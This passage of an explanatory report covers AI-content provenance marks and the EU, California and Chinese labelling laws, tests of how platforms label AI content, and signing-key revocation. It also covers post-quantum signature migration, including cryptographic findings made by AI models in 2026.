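A mark on a picture helps readers only if it survives distribution and someone shows it to them. Suppose the designer makes the lighthouse picture with ChatGPT. Images made with ChatGPT have had both a signed C2PA record and Google's SynthID watermark since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

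### From the generator to the reader

| Step | Signed record | Watermark | Who could still identify the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer downloads the file | Intact | Intact | Anyone with a C2PA validator or OpenAI's checking page |
| A friend takes a screenshot | Gone | Usually survives | Someone with a SynthID detector |
| A program converts or compresses the file | Often gone or broken | Usually survives light changes, but perhaps not heavy compression or cropping | Someone with a SynthID detector, if the watermark survives |
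| Someone uploads the original to a social network | The network may keep it or delete it | Usually survives | The network, if it reads either mark |
| The network displays the picture | Readers see it only if the network shows it | Invisible | The network, or a reader who checks the picture elsewhere |

The social network is in the best position to label the picture because it receives the uploaded file before making its own smaller copies. It can read the record then, even if it later deletes the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, which investigates online deception, that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

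If the network shows nothing, readers have to check for themselves. OpenAI's free page checks images, audio and PDFs, but only for OpenAI's own signals, and the result is inconclusive if it finds none. The Verge Today (2026) reports that in May Google announced SynthID checks for Chrome and Search. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, fact-checkers who don't know which generator made a picture must still try each company's detector. In August, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

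### Tests on five platforms

Indicator has twice posted AI-generated pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to see whether the platforms would label them. In the first test, published in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

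The second test, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, came out in March 2026. It used more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made the content, the device used to upload it, and the platform. Some failures began before the upload. Meta's website for generating images and videos didn't seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

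These rates may be out of date. The second test took place before the new rules in Europe and California, and before 27 May, when YouTube began automatically labelling undisclosed photorealistic AI content, according to the marketing company Passionfruit (2026). But the generators in the test all came from companies that had promised to mark their output, so platforms probably miss more content from other generators. The platforms' own figures are less useful. TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026), but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI-generated videos it missed.

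### Who attaches marks and who shows them

Google has persuaded several competitors to use its SynthID watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Among OpenAI's outputs, only images carry both a SynthID watermark and a signed record. According to OpenAI, its audio has only the watermark, and PDFs exported from its tools have only the record. Some older image models that OpenAI plans to retire are not covered, and coverage varies for customers who use its models through Microsoft Azure.

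Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photograph when the user takes it, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026). C2PA lists LinkedIn, YouTube and the US Defense Department's media site as displaying Content Credentials. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes LinkedIn's version as a small "CR" badge that readers can click to see whether AI was used, which camera or software made the picture, and who issued the record. Meta shows an "AI Info" label instead. It has also released a research demo that checks whether an image came from Meta AI, according to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

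The largest gap is open-weight generators, which people can download and run on their own computers. Marking is often a separate step in the software, so the user can delete it. Building the watermark into the weights makes it harder to remove. Signing pictures on the user's computer requires storing a private key there, which the user could extract. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* adds that the makers of many other generators have little incentive to mark their output.

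### What labels do to readers

Labels can make people distrust content without helping them judge whether it is true. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect.

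Billo also reports experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. This is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because Billo doesn't explain the scale and has an interest in the result, since it sells adverts made by people.

When some content is labelled, people may trust unlabelled content more than they should. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed news headlines to 5,271 people, some of whom saw fact-checkers' warnings on a portion of the false ones. That group judged the headlines without warnings to be more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. In a second experiment, about which headlines people would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The warnings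 were about falsehood, not AI, so the result may not fully apply to AI labels. But it suggests that showing provenance records on real photographs could help readers understand that a missing label proves nothing.

The Indicator figures show that a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake. If it labels 67% of the AI pictures, a quarter of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-generated. If it labels 14%, as Instagram did, 46% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated.

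### Three laws

The EU, California and China all now require some generators to mark their output, but they differ on what the platforms must do:

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force on 5 December 2026? | Yes | For generators, but not yet for platforms, model-hosting sites or cameras | Yes |
| Who must mark content | Providers of systems that generate pictures, video, audio or text | Makers of generators with over a million monthly users, except for text | Online services that generate content |
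| Is metadata alone enough? | No, under the code of practice, if the content can also hold a watermark | Doubtful | Yes for the hidden label, but many files also need a visible one |
| Must platforms tell readers? | Not under the marking rule | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation | Depends on other laws |

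#### The EU's Article 50

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so it now covers old and new systems. Breaches can be fined, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, reports the maximum.

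The article doesn't name a technology. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to put both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark on pictures, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. IPTC thinks C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Signatories must also offer a free detector and, by 2 February 2027, make the right detector easier to find, for example by adding a public signpost to the content that identifies the detector.

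For text, the code lets companies restrict the detector to experts because the results are less reliable. In OpenAI's tests, for example, its detector found the watermark in 69% of Spanish texts but only 42% of Romanian ones at a 1% false positive rate. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages with low detection rates.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. Signing such a code doesn't create a presumption of conformity either, according to the July regulation.

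A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires businesses and public bodies that use AI to visibly disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic AI content that resembles existing people, places or events and could pass for real. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most AI-generated or modified content needs only the machine-readable mark, so the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) overstates the requirement when it says that all such content in the EU now needs a label. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the metadata.

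#### California's act

An amendment delayed the start of California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) from January to 2 August 2026. Covered companies must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that text is exempt. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. A signed record alone would probably fail this test, since a screenshot removes it. A watermark is more likely to pass, if it can convey the information the act requires.

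The amendment, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), adds duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what it contains and not knowingly strip it. C2PA records should qualify, but a company's private watermark might not. Sites that offer models for download must not knowingly host generators that leave out the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must include a hidden disclosure by default, though users can turn it off.

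Each day that a generator's maker, a platform or a device maker breaks the law counts as a separate violation. A breach lasting a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company the size of Meta. The daily rule doesn't mention model-hosting sites.

#### China's measures

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata but need not sign it. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Any required visible label must normally stay on the file when a user downloads it.

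In China, platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If they find no label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, or they detect signs of AI, they must show a more tentative notice. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check the labelling, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains.

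Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Douyin and other large companies introduced measures to comply with the rules, which forbid tampering with labels. The rules set no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws. According to Billo, the regulator took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026.

### Should marking be mandatory?

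The best argument for a legal duty is that most people who post AI pictures aren't trying to deceive anyone and won't bother to remove the marks. If the big generators mark everything, platforms can label much of this content with little effort. Voluntary promises have produced patchy results. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that its second test showed such commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He is not neutral, but the records missing from Meta's own output support his view.

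Marking is much less effective against people who intend harm. They can use an open-weight generator without marks, delete the record or attack the watermark. The EU code forbids its signatories to promote tools for removing marks, but it doesn't bind propagandists who haven't signed it. If labels make unlabelled content more believable, everyone else's compliance could make the most dangerous fakes more convincing.

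California's threshold of a million monthly users exempts most small developers, though *California AI Transparency Act Operative* describes a bill before the state Assembly in July, SB 1000, that would remove the threshold. The state's rule for model-hosting sites has no size limit, so a site might have to reject a hobbyist's image generator even if the hobbyist has no duty to mark anything. The EU has no general exemption for small companies, but its code lets them use other companies' marking tools and charge heavy users of their detectors. Developers of open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata, while other signatories must prohibit removal. This makes open-source models easier to publish but leaves the largest gap open.

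Marking need not identify anyone, and OpenAI says its signals include no details about the user or the prompt. But signed metadata can hold more than the law requires. In April, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected that a draft of the EU code mentioned privacy in its sections on watermarks and logging but not in the one on signed metadata, although people disagree about which metadata counts as personal. The final code encourages companies to leave sensitive information out of any richer metadata they add. If such information is necessary or a user requests it, the code encourages companies to keep it separate from the AI mark.

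California's act has a similar weakness. Its ban on stripping provenance data protects data about the system that made the content, but not personal data. However, the act also protects digital signatures and excludes the information inside them from its definition of personal data. If a photographer at a protest signs pictures with a certificate in their own name, a platform that removes the signature to protect them could therefore be breaking the law from January.

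## Managing keys, revocation and changes of algorithm

The checks on model files, agents' tokens, cloud servers and pictures all depend on private keys staying secret and on the checker having a sound list of whose keys to trust. Anyone who signs things has to plan for keys leaking and lists going out of date, and for the possibility that someone may eventually break the signing algorithm.

### The life of a signing key

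A news agency that wants to sign its photographs would ideally generate the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures on request but doesn't release the private key. An intruder who takes over the agency's server can then get forged pictures signed, but only until the agency notices and cuts the connection. If the key were stored on an ordinary disk, the intruder could copy it and keep signing elsewhere after losing access to the server.

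A certificate authority then issues the agency a certificate, perhaps valid for a year. While the key is in use, the agency should record everything it signs so it can later tell its own signatures from a thief's. Before the certificate expires, the agency rotates the key, which means generating a new one, getting a certificate for it and destroying the old private key. Rotation limits how many pictures depend on any one key. The agency keeps the old certificate because readers still need it to check old pictures.

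If a thief gets the key, the agency tells the certificate authority, which revokes the certificate by publishing a signed notice that nobody should trust it from a certain date. Root keys have no authority above them to do this, so if one leaks, the makers of browsers, phones and validators have to remove it from their trust lists with a software update.

### Why the date of a signature matters

Say a thief copies the agency's key on 10 March 2026. The agency finds out on 2 April, its investigators work out when the theft happened, and the authority revokes the certificate with effect from 10 March. Someone who checks the agency's pictures in May might get these results:

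| Picture | Date in the record | Trusted time-stamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3 February | 3 February | Accepted |
| Genuine | 3 February | None | Rejected |
| Genuine | 15 March | 15 March | Rejected |
| Forged | 20 March | 20 March | Rejected |
| Forged and backdated | 3 February | 5 April | Rejected |

The thief can write any date into a record signed with the stolen key. A time-stamping authority prevents backdating by taking a hash of the signature, adding the time from its own clock and signing both, so the thief can't get a February stamp in April. Without a stamp, a validator can't distinguish a genuine picture from February from a backdated forgery, and a careful one has to reject both. The agency can make its genuine pictures verifiable again by signing them with a new key, if its records show which ones they are.

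If the investigators wrongly put the theft at 25 March and the key is revoked from that date, the forgery from 20 March passes. An earlier revocation date is safer but rules out more genuine pictures.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon had to revoke certificates in 2025 although nobody had stolen a key. On 27 August it released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. The camera has a multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, found that the camera would sign the combined picture even if part of it came from an unsigned file. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports.

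The suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack got a camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen, and it passed validation.

Nikon then told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* (2025) explains that a firmware fix would not have been enough, because pictures the faulty cameras had already signed would still have passed. But revoking every certificate also removes authentication from honest photographs. Time-stamps couldn't separate honest pictures from false ones, because the same cameras had signed both over the same period. The service had been open for little more than a week, so probably few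 honest pictures were affected.

Revocation also works only when validators check whether a certificate has been revoked. heise's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept the forged pictures. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* says Nikon paused the service while it worked on a fix. Owners would then need both new certificates and new firmware.

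### Limiting the damage from a stolen key

Signers have three main ways to limit what a thief can do with a key:

| Method | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived certificates | How long the thief can sign | Forgeries made in that time can stay valid |
| Transparency logs | How long the misuse stays hidden | Somebody has to watch the log |
| Revocation lists | How long others accept the thief's signatures | Somebody has to discover the theft, and validators have to fetch the list |

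A thief who copies a key halfway through the life of a one-year certificate has six months to use it. If the certificate lasts ten minutes, as it might with Sigstore's keyless signing, the thief has ten minutes at most. A script can sign thousands of files in that time, though, and each will have a timestamp from when the certificate was valid. If validators accept only signatures that are in a log, the owner can find all of these forgeries there and publish their hashes as a blocklist.

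Short-lived certificates suit programs with a permanent connection. A photographer in a war zone may be offline for days, and a processor's attestation certificate may have to last for years, so cameras and chips depend more on revocation. Validators therefore need a rule for when the revocation server doesn't answer. If they accept the signature, an attacker can get past the check by blocking the query. If they reject it, a server failure makes every picture look suspicious. C2PA encourages storing the server's answer in the picture, which avoids the query, but an answer from the day of signing can't reflect a key theft discovered later.

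### Quantum computers and records that have to last

An attacker with a large quantum computer would not need to steal private keys, because they could be worked out from the public ones, just as anyone who could factor 119 could find the private key in the small RSA example. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, explain that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break all the public-key cryptography then in use, including RSA and elliptic curves. A hardware security module would not help, since the attacker needs only the public key. Every key of the same type would become unsafe at about the same time.

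Encrypted data needs quantum-resistant algorithms before signatures do, because spies can collect the data now and decrypt it later. A signature forged in 2040 can't fool someone who checked the file in 2026, so a software update that users verify once, on installation, is safe if the publisher changes algorithm before quantum computers can break the old one.

An elliptic-curve signature on an archived photograph from 2026 may prove nothing to a court in 2045, because by then somebody could have forged the signature and backdated it. An old time-stamp has the same weakness if the time-stamping authority signed it with the same kind of algorithm.

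The archive can prevent this by getting a new time-stamp, made with a post-quantum algorithm, on the picture and its old signatures. It has to do this while the old signatures are still trustworthy. One stamp can cover millions of pictures if the archive combines their hashes in a Merkle tree. Hashes should resist quantum attacks much better than signatures do, because the best general quantum attack reduces the work of finding data that matches a given SHA-256 hash from about 2<sup>256</sup> steps to 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still infeasible.

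Model files need the same care if a hospital may have to show in 2040 which model advised on a treatment in 2026. Hardware needs attention even earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that the algorithms for firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust are especially hard to update. New devices without quantum-resistant protection may have to be discarded, which could include the chips that sign attestation reports.

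### The cost of bigger signatures

Post-quantum signatures take up more space. Ed25519 is a modern elliptic-curve scheme, ML-DSA is NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, and SLH-DSA is a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

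The larger keys and signatures of ML-DSA-65 don't matter for a 14-gigabyte model and hardly matter for a photograph. A C2PA record might contain one signature on the claim, one on the time-stamp, and two certificates to support each, with a signature and a public key in every certificate. These six signatures and four keys take up 512 bytes with Ed25519. With ML-DSA-65 they take up about 28 kilobytes, which is roughly half a percent of a five-megabyte picture.

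The difference causes more trouble for signed text. As invisible characters, those 28 kilobytes would become about 109, even if the message were one sentence. It would also affect an agent that signs every web request, because one ML-DSA-65 signature takes 4,412 characters in a request header, and many servers limit a header to about 8,000. The problem is worst for the watermark that hides a signature in a text's wording. At five words per bit, an ML-DSA-65 signature would need 132,360 words, the length of a long novel.

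### What AI found in 2026

AI models have now begun to find mathematical weaknesses that human reviewers missed. Until this year, most planners assumed that quantum computers were the main threat to signatures.

The HAWK attack was the first prominent case involving signatures. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition and had withstood two years of expert review. It relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in that lattice that makes the key easier to find. Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in the field. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key from about 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack but would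 have needed keys twice as big for the intended security, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The attack affected no signatures in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack doesn't apply to other schemes.

An attack like this is also easy to confirm. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. It is much harder to check a claim that an impractical attack has become slightly less impractical.

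In October, another Claude model made ECDSA, a signature algorithm that secures many websites, look a little safer. ECDSA often uses curves that NIST adopted in 2000. The NSA supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve without saying where it came from. The hash of the seed sets one of the curve's parameters, so sceptics suspected that the NSA had tried seeds until it got a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

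The model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with a computer's clock time. For P-256, the most common of these curves, that time fell on 16 August 1997, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* adds that the NSA published the first number from each run that gave a valid curve. Someone could still have picked a convenient starting time, but the recovered times fall within about a year, or some 30 million seconds, so a weakness rarer than one curve in 30 million would have been hard to find that way. One seed and several other constants remain unexplained. The finding gives no way to forge an ECDSA signature and does not affect Ed25519, which uses a different curve.

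The post-quantum standards came under scrutiny on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem that ML-DSA relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, says that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks would take much less work than that and are already impractical. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the lattice's basic building block gets larger, but ML-DSA reaches higher security levels by adding more blocks of the same size.

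ML-DSA signatures are therefore still sound. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of ML-DSA and FN-DSA, a related scheme, to do nothing for now. But the result raises a long-term concern. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic says it now has less confidence in lattices with this kind of structure and more in those without it.

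The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the public knows much less about them. The companies say the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that US agencies had already confirmed on 2 December that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use. None of them has said whether signatures are affected.

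The companies advise moving to the post-quantum standards, which are unaffected. This suggests, but does not confirm, a problem with RSA, elliptic curves or something similar. If so, website certificates and most signatures on models and pictures may need replacing before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

### Deadlines, and where the signing standards stand

Governments and companies have set these dates for the change:

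| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies, for other systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| Large organisations in the UK | A plan, then full migration | 2028 and 2035 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
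| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Its own systems | 2027, brought forward from 2029 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the federal deadline. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* specifies that, for the most important systems, the deadline is 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. According to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, Cloudflare's chief executive announced the company's new date after the NSA's warning.

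The standards for signing models and media were late to start moving to post-quantum signatures. In 2025, version 2.2 of the Content Credentials specification allowed RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 signatures, all of which a large quantum computer would break. Sigstore's format had codes for the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA by then but marked them as experimental. OpenSSF Model Signing uses Sigstore's format, so it depends partly on Sigstore's progress. Publishers who need signatures to last should ask their suppliers when post-quantum signing will work end to end, because a signature is of little use until other people's software can check it.

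### Making algorithms replaceable

The lattice papers are a good reason to plan for another change of algorithm after ML-DSA. A system is crypto-agile if its owner can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

Naming the algorithm in each signed record helps software handle old and new signatures side by side. But the verifier must keep its own list of acceptable algorithms, because otherwise a forger can name a broken one. The list can include cutoff dates. For example, the verifier could accept an ECDSA signature after 2031 only if a post-quantum time-stamp shows that it was made before the cutoff.

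A publisher can also sign with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65; the two signatures together take up 3,373 bytes. Older software can check the Ed25519 signature, while newer software should require both, so that a forger would have to break two algorithms based on unrelated mathematics. If software accepts either signature, adding the second weakens security, because a forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm. CIRG encourages such combinations and recommends the highest security level that each application can support.

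Adding a signature to a published model is fairly easy, because the signature is in a separate file. A picture can get a new manifest that refers to the old one. Trust lists are harder to change, because validators use the old algorithm to check the update that delivers the new root keys. The update therefore has to arrive before anyone can forge signatures made with the old algorithm. A chip with a single verification key fixed at the factory can't receive a new one, so its designers would have to build in a post-quantum key from the start, along with enough memory and processing power to use it.
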